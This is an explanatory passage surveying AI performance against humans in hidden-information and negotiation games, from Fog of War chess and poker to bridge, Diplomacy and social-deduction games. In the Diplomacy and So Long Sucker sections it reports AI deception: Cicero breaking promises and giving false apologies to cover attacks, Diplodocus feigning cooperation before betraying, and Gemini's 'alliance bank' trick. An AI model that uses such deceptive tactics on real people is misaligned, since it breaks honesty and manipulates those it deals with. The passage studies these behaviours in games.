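Ignoring positions in this way isn't always correct in theory, since an ignored position could affect the right move, but it works well in practice. The limit of three moves also helps. With it, the normal program scored 70 percent over 1,000 games against a version without it. Moves that briefly gain some probability during the calculation are often errors that more time would remove.

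Obscuro played 117 games against people rated between 1450 and 2006. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 of them, for reasons such as lost connections and opponents clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100 games and lost 3. It then played 20 games over two days against the top-ranked human, who was rated 2318 and could study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro won 16 and lost 4.

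Two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 1.2 percent of the time. So Obscuro was probably the better player, but 20 games are too few to show by how much. If the games were independent, its true winning rate against this person could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. All the games were played at three minutes plus two seconds a move, which is fast but usual for this game. People did much better against Leela with a rook handicap when they had more time, and this match can't show whether more time would also help against Obscuro.

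### A real-time game with a public scoreboard

Generals.io players command armies on a grid with a random layout and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. They see only the squares they own and the neighbouring ones. A scoreboard shows each side's total land and army, which gives clues about the opponent's hidden moves. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that competed in Generals.io's public rankings from April to June 2026. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and was first in all ten weekly rankings. Against humans, it won 877 of 1,069 games, or 82 percent. It won 70 percent of its games against players rated 100 or higher, which is near the top of the human range.

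Most of the evidence about the very best players comes from two people. The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu. The second result is less certain, since an equal player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3 percent of the time. These records include 15 games played after the test period, with the agent unchanged. Nobody arranged the rated games in advance, and 256 games against one person aren't 256 independent tests. The short turns may also favor a machine, because the agent needed only about 0.03 seconds to choose a move.

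According to MIT News, researchers had long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose ones when information is hidden. The Generals.io agent is evidence against this. It used a standard learning method with a bonus for staying unpredictable, learned only from wins and losses, and did no search. For actual play, the researchers averaged the network over roughly its last thousand rounds of training, which probably helped it against playing styles that its latest version no longer faced in training.

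The agent seems to have learned to guess where the enemy general is without listing the possible locations. Straka and colleagues found that one part of the network usually focused near the general before the agent had seen it. After the armies had met, that part focused most on the correct 3 × 3 block of squares 32 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for a random guess.

### Why the stronger player still loses some games

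Hidden information no longer keeps machines from playing these games well, but it changes how good players have to play. In Fog of War chess, if a player's moves are predictable, the opponent can work out where all the pieces are and is then playing ordinary chess. In poker, the shuffle creates some of the uncertainty, because a player could make the same bet with many different hands. Fog of War chess has no shuffle, so players have to create that uncertainty themselves by randomising their moves, and some of those moves will turn out badly.

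Zhang and Sandholm give an endgame in which Obscuro, slightly behind, can sacrifice a rook and then attack the king with its bishop from either of two directions. If it chooses at random, it wins at once half the time and is left far behind the other half. This is probably the best play against a perfect opponent. It would be wiser to wait for a weak opponent to make mistakes, but Obscuro doesn't adjust to its opponent. It can also lose within a few moves of the opening, when it takes a small calculated risk and the enemy queen happens to be attacking its king. Even a beginner who plays the right moves will sometimes beat it this way.

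Such guesses don't limit the machine's edge much. Suppose a share g of all games comes down to an even guess that skill can't improve. The weaker side would then win at least g/2 of all games. Players rated below 2006 won only 3 games in 100 against Obscuro, which suggests that g was no more than about 6 percent in those games. Obscuro also beat an opponent that moved at random 1,000 times in a row. A much stronger player usually wins before a guess becomes necessary. Guesses matter more between closely matched players, because they add noise to the results.

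The best humans win more often in these games than in ordinary chess, where, judging by the ratings, they would score about 2 percent against the top engines.

| Game | Human | Games | Human's score | Implied Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 20 | 15% | 300 |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 20 | 20% | 240 |
| Generals.io | Mithraaaa | 256 | 26% | 180 |
| Barrage Stratego, with search | Niemeijer | 50 | 33% | 120 |
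| Generals.io | shimatetsu | 50 | 36% | 100 |

We can't credit the whole difference to hidden information, because these programs are new and chess engines have had decades of development. Human play is less developed too, since Fog of War chess had about 19,000 active players on its main website in 2025, and there are far fewer strong Stratego players. The Elo figures are also rougher than usual. Sokota and colleagues warn that randomised play can make the gap between two players smaller than their results against a third would predict.

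At these rates, a human would still rarely win a ten-game match. The chance of finishing ahead would be less than 1 percent at Fog of War chess, about 2 percent for Mithraaaa against the Generals.io agent, and about 9 percent at Barrage, compared with 44 percent for the backgammon grandmaster. So hidden information without dice lets humans win some games, but the machine's advantage shows after far fewer games than in backgammon.

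People might still find a weakness in Ataraxos. Researchers could calculate a limit on what anyone can win from the poker program Cepheus, but Perolat and colleagues note that the same calculation is infeasible for Stratego. People needed another program to find KataGo's encirclement weakness, and Niemeijer had only 20 games to look for a similar one in Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can now search for much longer.

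## What changes with partners or more than one opponent?

Libratus, Obscuro and the Stratego version of Ataraxos each played against one opponent at a time. In that setting, an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, but the guarantee no longer holds with a third player, even if the game is still zero-sum.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each choose heads or tails at the same time. If one player differs from the other two, that player loses 2 points, and the others gain 1 each. If all three match, nobody gains or loses points. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails, because a player who switched alone would lose 2 points instead of breaking even. But if Ann follows the heads equilibrium while Bob and Carol follow the tails equilibrium, Ann loses 2 points every round.

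Choosing at random doesn't protect her either. If she tosses a coin while Bob and Carol both keep choosing tails, she is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round. No other mix of heads and tails guarantees her a better average. Bob and Carol can cause this loss without conspiring, just by happening to have the same habit.

Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. On a clock face, for example, three players could stand at 12, 4 and 8, four hours apart. But if each player picks a spot from a different equilibrium, they could end up at 12, 11 and 1, and the player at 12 would have an opponent an hour away on each side.

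Equilibria are also hard to find with more than two players. According to Brown and Sandholm, even the best complete algorithms can handle only a handful of strategies per player.

### Pluribus at a table of six

Brown and Sandholm therefore designed Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold'em, to consistently beat people, including elite professionals, rather than to reach an equilibrium.

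Like Libratus, Pluribus has a stored strategy computed through regret minimisation and works out a more detailed one during play. It usually does this from the second betting round, one round earlier than Libratus.

Calculating to the end of the hand would take too long with six players, so Pluribus often has to stop partway and estimate what the rest is worth. It assumes that each remaining player can then choose among four strategies, the stored one and three versions of it that lean toward folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus bet only with its best hands, for example, its opponents could choose to fold more. Accounting for these responses pushes Pluribus toward a strategy that is harder to exploit.

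The researchers tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In one experiment, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played against one copy of Pluribus. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies. All the results below use the same luck correction as the DeepStack match.

| Human side | Copies of Pluribus | Hands | Pluribus's edge (mbb a hand) | Standard error | P value |
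|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 13 professionals | 1 | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Darren Elias | 5 | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5 | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

An edge of 48 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) a hand is large for this format. Someone who folds every hand at a six-player table loses about 250 mbb a hand, because the two forced bets cost 1.5 big blinds every six hands. Pluribus won about a fifth of that amount per hand, and Libratus won roughly the same fraction of what a player who always folds would lose in the two-player game.

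Pluribus was very probably the better player, but the size of its edge is uncertain. The 95 percent range around 48 runs from about −1 to 97, so by that measure the first experiment alone doesn't quite rule out a tie. The second experiment gave a P value of 0.014 for Elias and Ferguson together. If we combine the two, a program no better than the professionals would do at least this well only about once in 500 attempts.

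Adding opponents also spreads the losses across more people. Pluribus won its 48 mbb a hand from five people, so each of them lost a little under 10 mbb a hand to it on average. It takes a very long time to tell a loss that small from bad luck, and Brown and Sandholm couldn't establish how well any individual in the pool of 13 had played.

### Why did Pluribus win without the guarantee?

With more than two players, regret minimisation still stops using any action that is always worse than some alternative. Over the course of training, it also still does as well on average as the best single fixed strategy would have done. Both properties help a program against opponents who make mistakes, but they don't make it unbeatable.

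Poker probably also gives opponents little chance to combine against one player. Most players usually fold early, which often leaves two people contesting the pot, and the rules forbid collusion. Bob's and Carol's choices are less likely to combine at Ann's expense when Bob and Carol are also trying to take each other's money. In Diplomacy, by contrast, players form alliances by talking.

The experiments made cooperation even harder. The professionals played under aliases and didn't know who else was taking part, and the copies of Pluribus couldn't recognise one another. We therefore don't know how Pluribus would do against five professionals who worked together.

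### Mahjong against a strong field

Mahjong has four players, each with up to 13 hidden tiles. They draw and discard until someone completes a winning hand, and their points over several rounds decide the final ranking. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a program from Microsoft Research Asia that plays Japanese mahjong.

In four-player mahjong, a player with a big lead in the last round may do best to let someone in third or fourth place win it. Training a program only on round scores would penalize this. Suphx instead used a second network to predict the game's final result after each round, and was trained on the change in that prediction. In one game it had a large lead and a good hand, but discarded the safest tile instead of trying to win the round, and finished first.

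Suphx first learned from the records of strong human players, then improved through self-play. Early in self-play it had access to every tile, including those in other players' hands. The researchers gradually removed this information until it had only what a normal player would see. It learned faster this way than a program trained without the extra information from the start.

Suphx played 5,760 games on Tenhou, a Japanese website, in a room open to players ranked 4 dan or higher. The site reserved its top room for humans ranked 7 dan or higher. Suphx reached a peak rank of 10 dan and a "stable rank", a measure of long-run performance, of 8.74 dan. Human players who had also reached 10 dan had a combined stable rank of 7.46 dan in the room where Suphx played.

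| Finishing place | Suphx | Top humans |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29.3% | 28.0% |
| Second | 27.5% | 26.8% |
| Third | 24.4% | 24.7% |
| Last | 18.7% | 20.5% |

The two records are much closer than the ranks suggest. Much of Suphx's advantage came from finishing last about two fewer times per 100 games, because Tenhou's system penalizes last places heavily. If the games were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large in last places about 1 percent of the time, and a difference as large as the one in first places about 10 percent of the time.

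The comparison was also indirect. Suphx did better than the best humans against a field of strong but mostly weaker players, without having to beat the best humans themselves. Those top players played mostly in the top room and only occasionally in this one, so they may not have been at their best there.

LuckyJ, a later program from the Chinese company Tencent, had a wider margin over top humans. TechNode's *Tencent's mahjong AI sets new gaming record on international mahjong platform* (2023) gives its stable rank on Tenhou as 10.68, compared with about 7.4 for top humans. LuckyJ also beat six professionals in person at Guobiao mahjong, which uses the official Chinese rules. This tested it directly against top humans, but TechNode gives no scores or number of games, so it is hard to judge how much luck was involved.

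### Dou dizhu, with copies for partners

In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, one player (the landlord) plays against two others (the peasants). The landlord starts with more cards, and the first player to run out of cards wins for their side. The peasants can help each other only through the cards they play.

Sokota and colleagues tested a version of Ataraxos for this game against two earlier programs, DouZero (2021) and PerfectDou (2022), on 10,000 deals, playing each deal again with the roles reversed. Ataraxos scored 0.350 ± 0.016 points a deal against DouZero and 0.199 ± 0.015 against PerfectDou. PerfectDou beat DouZero by 0.142 points a deal.

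No humans took part, so these results show which program is strongest but not how any of them compares with a good human player. The same program also controlled both peasants, so although each saw only its own cards, it had a partner that chose moves exactly as it did.

### Why copies understand each other so well

Brown and Sandholm treat the five-on-five video game Dota 2 as a two-player game. Teammates want the same thing and can communicate as much as they like, so in theory each team can act as one player. Partners who can't share everything they know need some kind of code to signal to each other.

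The card game Hanabi shows how well such a code can work. Two to five players cooperate to build five coloured stacks in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. They hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own. On a turn, a player gives a teammate a limited hint, discards a card or tries to play one. Sokota and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each number of players:

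| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

Every player in these games was a copy of Ataraxos, and copies can share a code without discussing it. Suppose a player can truthfully tell a teammate either that a card is red or that it is a 2. If both know that a colour hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep it," the choice of hint also tells the teammate what to do with the card. The opposite rule would work equally well. Self-play may produce either rule by chance, but two copies will always use the same one.

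A stranger may use the opposite rule and play exactly the cards they should keep. If self-play settles ten such rules by chance, two programs trained separately will agree on all ten only once in 1,024 times. This is the heads-or-tails problem again, but between players who want to help each other. Each code works well if everyone uses it, but one player using a different code can ruin the game.

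Training a program only with copies of itself doesn't reward it for learning an unfamiliar partner's signaling conventions or for making its own easy to guess. We therefore can't judge from near-perfect Hanabi scores how well Ataraxos would play with a person. A person could learn its habits over many games, but would have to work them out from its play.

### Bridge, where the code can't be secret

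In bridge, each player has one partner and two opponents. Each player gets 13 cards, and the two partnerships then bid in an auction. A bid states how many of the 13 rounds of play, called tricks, the partnership will win, and which suit, if any, will be trumps. The highest bid becomes the contract. One member of the side that won the auction, the declarer, then plays both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table as the "dummy".

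Players also use bids to describe their cards to their partners. There are only 35 bids, and each must be higher than the last, while a partner could hold any of about 8.1 billion hands. Partnerships therefore agree in advance on what their bids mean, and a bid in one suit may describe length in another. But a pair that keeps bidding higher to exchange more information may end up in a contract it can't make. The opponents also hear every bid, and the rules entitle them to know what the pair has agreed each one means.

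This problem is different from having a lot of hidden information. Once the dummy is on the table, the declarer sees 26 cards, and the opponents' 26 can be split between them in 10,400,600 ways. That is about six times the number of ways to deal two hold'em hands, but far fewer than the 10^33 arrangements in Stratego. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes card play as relatively easy for programs and bidding as very challenging.

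A deal from the 2018 World Computer-Bridge Championship shows one of the difficulties, which is that bidding can give opponents useful information. Q-Plus Bridge had bid to win 12 tricks with hearts as trumps. Its opponent, WBridge5, held two certain heart tricks and would have defeated the contract by passing, but it doubled to increase the penalty. The double revealed that the hearts were badly placed, so Q-Plus Bridge switched to a contract for 12 tricks without trumps and made it.

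Programs had weaknesses in card play as well. One common method, which bridge players call double-dummy analysis, works out the best play as if everyone could see all the cards, so it ignores the chance that an opponent will guess wrong. On the last deal of the 2018 final, a defender at each table calculated that the declarer could win whatever the defender did, and gave away the contract. After WBridge5's developer fixed a fault that had affected its defence, the program replayed the deal. This time the defender left the declarer with a guess, and the declarer guessed wrong.

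### What NukkAI's program beat in 2022

In March 2022 the French company NukkAI announced that its program NooK had beaten eight world champions. According to Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, each champion played as declarer against two robots, and NooK then faced the same robots. The champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten. Freethink's *This AI can finally tell humans why we're losing* reports that NooK did better in 67 of the 80 sets, and that margin is far too large to be explained by luck.

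There was no auction, though, and the declarer controls the dummy's cards, so NooK never had to cooperate with a partner. It also never played against the champions. Vanian (2022), in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, quotes an objection from Noam Brown, co-creator of Pluribus, who called bidding the hardest part of bridge and said adaptable humans are much harder to play with than a fixed program. He concluded that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge for A.I."

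Results against robots can be a poor guide to results against people. In February 2026, Josh Rosenbluth won a 2,066-player event in which everyone played with and against robots. He told Jessy (2026), in *Josh Rosenbluth Wins the Spring 2026 NABC Robot Individual*, that robots require their own strategies in both bidding and play. After he learned them, he could compete in these events with world-class players who are far better than he is at ordinary bridge. NooK may likewise have been better than the champions at beating those particular robots but no better at beating people.

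### Has a program beaten expert pairs since?

No program appears to have beaten expert pairs in a published match at the full game of bridge, with bidding and disclosure. According to *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024), no AI was known to consistently outperform top humans. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025) reports the exact solution of every bridge ending with seven cards left in each hand, assuming all the cards are visible. It also says there has been "virtually no progress" in bidding since the work of Matthew Ginsberg, who created the robot GIB around the turn of the century.

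The bridge program GIB plays well by ordinary standards. In an experiment by BBO, a large online bridge site, an advanced version finished 60th out of 618 in a tournament, in the top tenth. The field was club-level, far below the standard of a world championship.

More recent general methods have struggled too. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested algorithms that language models helped find, with each program playing both partners on its side. A version that combined a neural network with search lost to WBridge5 by an average of 1,253 to 1,412 points a deal. Versions that used written rules of thumb instead lost by about 2,000, partly because one of them kept bidding up to contracts it couldn't make. These are heavy defeats, since a contract that earns the bonus for game is usually worth 400 to 620 points, but they are weak evidence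 about what a purpose-built bridge system could do.

Disclosure is a further problem for programs that learn to bid by themselves. At the 2018 computer championship, each team consisted of four copies of the same program, so partners automatically shared a code. To play against people, a program would also have to explain that code, which may exist only as millions of numbers in a network. BBO's newer robot, Ben, learned from hundreds of millions of deals played by humans on the site, but BBO takes the explanations of Ben's bids from GIB. If a bid has a different meaning in GIB's system, Ben's opponents get the wrong explanation.

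Nobody has shown that experts would beat a modern program built for the whole game of bridge, either. The auction and the need for partners to share a code are more likely reasons why bridge has remained hard for programs than the amount of hidden information, since programs have overcome far more of that in Stratego. Researchers have also put little work into bridge compared with poker or Go, which is probably another reason.

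## Can people hold their own in games of negotiation and deception?

In Diplomacy, unlike bridge, players have to find their own allies and can never be sure of them. Seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn begins with private conversations, in which players can promise anything and no rule makes them keep their word. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them together.

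All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it. Players can support each other's units, and much of the negotiation is about this support. England might attack Belgium because France has promised to support the attack. If France has ordered something else, the attack fails, and England finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed.

Experienced players often agree to a draw after combining to stop a leader from reaching 18 centres. In a common scoring system, a player with C centres at the end of a drawn game then receives

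score = C² / (sum of every player's C²).

If the players finish with 12, 8, 6, 4, 4, 0 and 0 centres, the leader receives 144/276, or 52 percent, of the points, and the player with 8 receives 23 percent. Seven equal players would average 14.3 percent each.

### Why a promise is harder to judge than a hidden card

A poker player's cards are fixed before the betting starts, so a program can assign a probability to each possible hand. In Diplomacy, France may still be undecided when England asks for help. Its decision depends partly on what England says, what Germany has offered France in private, and whether France expects England to attack next year.

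Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that talk has no value in a purely adversarial game like chess or heads-up poker, because each side should ignore anything the other wants it to believe. Diplomacy players share some interests, at least for a few turns, so they gain by believing some messages. Because the game has seven players, they also can't rely on an equilibrium strategy to keep them from losing on average.

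Being the better tactician isn't enough either, because the other players can form a coalition. A player with 12 units is probably the strongest on the board, but the others may have 22 between them. If they all attack, good moves will only delay the defeat.

### Self-play learned habits that people don't share

Researchers began with a version of Diplomacy that bans messages, so players can communicate only through their moves. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a neural network on more than 150,000 human games, and it beat the older programs built on hand-written rules. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) then introduced DORA, a program that learned entirely from self-play, without human games.

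DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It scored 87 percent in 26 games against top players, or 78 percent after a correction for random variation, even though the players could practise against it first. It did much worse with seven players. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, scored 11 percent, a little less than an equal share of 14 percent, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1 percent.

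The researchers also trained a second version of DORA from a different random start. A single copy of either version scored only 3 to 8 percent when it played with six copies of the other. A support order works only if it matches the ally's move exactly, so two players who want to cooperate can still fail if one expects an attack from the north and the other from the south. As in Hanabi, copies of one program share habits that a separately trained program or a person may not have.

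Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but tied it to human habits. In its simplest form, their method predicts that a player will choose action a with probability

p(a) ∝ h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where h(a) is how often people choose that action in similar positions, Q(a) is its estimated value, and λ sets how strongly habit counts. Suppose people choose one action 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, but the second is worth 0.02 more, or 2 percent of the points in a game. With λ at 0.1, the method predicts the second action 12 percent of the time. With λ at 0.01 it predicts 45 percent, and with λ at 0.001 almost 100 percent.

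The program Diplodocus models its opponents with a range of λ values, from 0.0001 to 0.1, because some people follow habit more than others. After the first turn, it uses a very low λ for its own moves. It therefore searches for the most profitable response to fairly human play.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and one other program, in 200 games, each with one program and six people. The 62 human players ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an AI, but not which player it was.

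| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 points |
| Highest-rated human | 13 | 25% | 6 points |
| Third-highest-rated human | 57 | 22% | 3 points |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 points |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by rating among the 43 participants that played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. Chance alone would rarely produce the gap between Diplodocus and DORA, but it could easily explain the small gap between Diplodocus and the best people. The tournament therefore shows that Diplodocus played at expert level, but not whether it was superhuman.

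Diplodocus also learned to signal and betray without words. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's program Cicero, described one game to Dharna and colleagues. Diplodocus, playing Italy, took one of his home centres and then repeatedly gave his units support they didn't need. He took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus attacked. Zijlstra later borrowed some of its ideas, and says they helped him match the program's results for a long time in one tournament.

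### How Cicero negotiates

In 2022 Meta combined this kind of planning with a language model to play the full game. Cicero learned from about 125,000 online games, of which about 40,000 included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in all. During each turn it does the following:

1. It predicts every player's orders from the position, the recent moves and its conversations with that player, based on what people did in similar situations.
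2. It adjusts the predictions toward moves that would benefit each player, as Diplodocus does. It then looks for its own best response, with a small penalty for orders that don't fit what it has said.
3. For each conversation, it chooses a pair of plans: the orders it intends to give and orders it would like the other player to give. It considers only orders the other player might plausibly agree to.
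4. A language model writes a message that fits both plans. Filters then remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the plans or would give away too much.
5. It repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits its latest plan when time runs out.

Basing the language model's messages on a plan made them much better. Experts judged 93 percent of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its planned moves, compared with 76 percent for a language model that was given neither the position nor the plan. They rated 37 percent of Cicero's messages as high quality, compared with 21 percent of the other model's.

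Cicero predicts whether a player will keep a promise from what people usually did after similar messages and whether breaking the promise would benefit that player. It doesn't explicitly decide whether the player is lying. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offers to stop fighting England. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will retreat, and starts to withdraw its own forces. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero abandon two important provinces, Cicero keeps its armies there because leaving would expose it to attack.

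### Forty games against people who weren't expecting a machine

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8 percent of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

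If Cicero's scores varied as much from game to game as Diplodocus's did, the standard error of its average score was about 4.5 points. Cicero was therefore very probably much better than the average league player, but 40 games are too few to rank it reliably against the best players. At least one person in the league had a better record.

The conditions also favoured a machine in two ways. Negotiation lasted only five minutes a turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped to hide Cicero's mistakes. The website told users in general terms that it had taken part in AI research, but players didn't know that these games included a program, so they couldn't agree to attack it. One player mentioned a suspicion after a game, but nobody in the league identified Cicero as a program.

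### Was it the talk or the tactics?

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games in which people knew they faced a computer. Each game had two to four people, recruited from Diplomacy forums, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

This result overstates Cicero's advantage, because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games. It would have won 20 or more only about 1 percent of the time, so it was probably still the better player. Copies of Cicero may also have cooperated more easily with one another than with people.

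Cicero averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven countries. The difference was largest for Austria, where Cicero finished with 7.9 centres on average and people with 1.0. For Italy, Cicero averaged only slightly more, with 4.1 centres against 3.9.

To measure how much the conversations contributed, the researchers had Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, four copies could not send messages. The other three could use full English, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games, depending on the game. The most useful kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres (95 percent range −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

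Cicero's tactics therefore explain most of its success against copies of itself. People may react differently to silence or nonsense, so conversation may have mattered more in the human games. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found strong correlations between how people negotiated and how well they did. This could be because good negotiation wins games, or because good tacticians also tend to negotiate well.

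### People persuaded better but hardly ever caught a lie

In the 24 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people for their planned moves before each round of negotiation and read Cicero's plans directly. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages.

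| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. They may have argued better, but players may also have distrusted machines, and they became fairly good at recognising Cicero during a game. Players suspected 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from people.

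Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did. It broke its word to people in about 0.8 percent of messages, while people broke their word to each other in 1.5 percent. However, the software that compared promises with orders was rough, and only about half the broken promises it flagged were real.

People also marked their own lies, which made up about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero and 2 percent of those to other people. Recipients flagged 162 of the 2,276 messages between humans as lies, but caught only five of the 45 real ones. Flagging 162 messages at random would have caught about three, so these players were barely better than chance at detecting each other's lies in text.

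Counting false statements also misses some of Cicero's deception. Zijlstra says that when Cicero planned to attack someone, its filters often rejected every honest message as a strategic mistake, so it sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, and the player would often forgive it and keep cooperating. This worked less well when Cicero repeated it with the same player.

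People were more persuasive than Cicero, but not by enough to make up for its better tactics. Turns lasted ten minutes, and Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for people. Slower games would give people more time for detailed plans. Bakhtin and colleagues expect such games to be harder for a program, but neither study tested them.

### Finding the liar in Mafia and Avalon

Diplomacy mixes negotiation with a lot of tactics, but Mafia, also known as Werewolf, depends almost entirely on talk. A few players secretly belong to the mafia and know one another. All the players discuss who the mafia might be and vote someone out, and then the mafia secretly eliminates one of the others. The mafia wins if it outnumbers the rest, and the rest win if they remove all of the mafia.

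*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) tested an AI in 21 text-chat games of Mafia, with 64 human players in total and one AI in each game. The AI won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as an ordinary player. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, first to decide whether to speak and then to write the message. It then waited about a second per word to imitate typing.

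The win rate is a poor measure of the AI's skill. Mafia is a team game and the AI was one of about eight players, so it could play badly and still win with good teammates. The sample is also so small that a player with a 50% chance of winning each game could easily win anywhere from 6 to 15 of 21 games.

People knew that each game included an AI, and 59.6 percent of their guesses after the game identified it correctly. A random guess would have been right only about 15 percent of the time, because each person had about seven other players to choose from. Eckhaus and colleagues still take the result as a sign that people struggled to detect the AI.

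Avalon is a similar game with more evidence to reason about. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with four Good players and two Evil ones. Players repeatedly choose a group to go on a quest, and any Evil member of the group can secretly make the quest fail. Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed ones.

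Some of the reasoning is plain logic. Suppose there are five players, two of them Evil, and two quests have failed, one with Alice and Bob and the other with Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one Evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, is Good. Some smaller reasoning models gave Eve a 50 percent chance of being Evil.

The researchers' program, GRAIL, does this reasoning with a separate probability model trained on more than 100,000 past games. A language model reads the conversation, raises or lowers the estimated chance that each player is Evil, and writes GRAIL's messages. GRAIL approves a group only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil.

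In the human trial, two people played Evil against a Good team of one person and three copies of GRAIL. The people were novices and didn't know that any of the players were AI. The Good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL, and 4 of 15 when OpenAI's o4-mini replaced GRAIL.

Ten wins out of 15 is compatible with a true win rate from about 38 to 88 percent. The trial also included no all-human games for comparison, so we don't know how often four people would have won as Good. GRAIL never played Evil, so the trial tested only its ability to detect deception. GRAIL's guesses about who was Evil were less confident against people than against other programs, which Rahimirad and colleagues take as a sign that people were the better deceivers.

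### Where the 88.4 percent comes from

The most striking result in favour of people comes from So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win, so every alliance must end in betrayal. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), the website that ran the experiment, reports that people won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88.4 percent. Each person played against three language models and would have been expected to win 25 percent of games if all four players were equally skilled.

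The site tried to check whether people quit when they were losing. Of about 2,900 games that people started playing but didn't finish, only 20 ended after the human was eliminated. But 98 percent ended before anyone was eliminated, when a player could already have been confused or in a bad position. Unfinished games outnumbered finished ones almost five to one, so the people who stayed may have been better than average.

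The opponents were also fairly weak. They came from six fast or openly available models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B. None was the strongest general-purpose model of early 2026, and none had been trained for this game.

The models also failed to work together. When a model captured a pile of chips and could eliminate one, it chose another model's chip 86 percent of the time. Choosing evenly among opponents would give 67 percent with all four players still in the game, since two of a model's three opponents are other models. The person could let the models weaken each other and then beat any that remained.

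The site also concludes that keeping quiet is the best strategy, because people rarely attacked Qwen3 32B, the model with the highest win rate against them. But people attacked each model roughly in proportion to how often they met it. Qwen3 got 3.9 percent of the human attacks and held about 6 percent of the AI seats in the games for which the site lists the opponents. For Kimi K2, the figures were 51.1 percent and about 55 percent.

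The 88.4 percent is good evidence that people who finished a game could beat these models at So Long Sucker, but very little evidence of how they would do against a purpose-built system like Cicero.

### Success against other models doesn't carry over

The same website first had four models play 146 games against each other. Gemini 3 Flash won 70 percent of the longest games, partly by offering to keep other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then closing the bank. Against people, it won 3.7 percent of its games. People may easily see through a trick that works on language models, though other conditions also changed.

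Other experiments are also limited because they included no human players. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model to play Diplomacy without messages. The model averaged 23 percent of the points against a pool of programs that included Cicero without its planning step.

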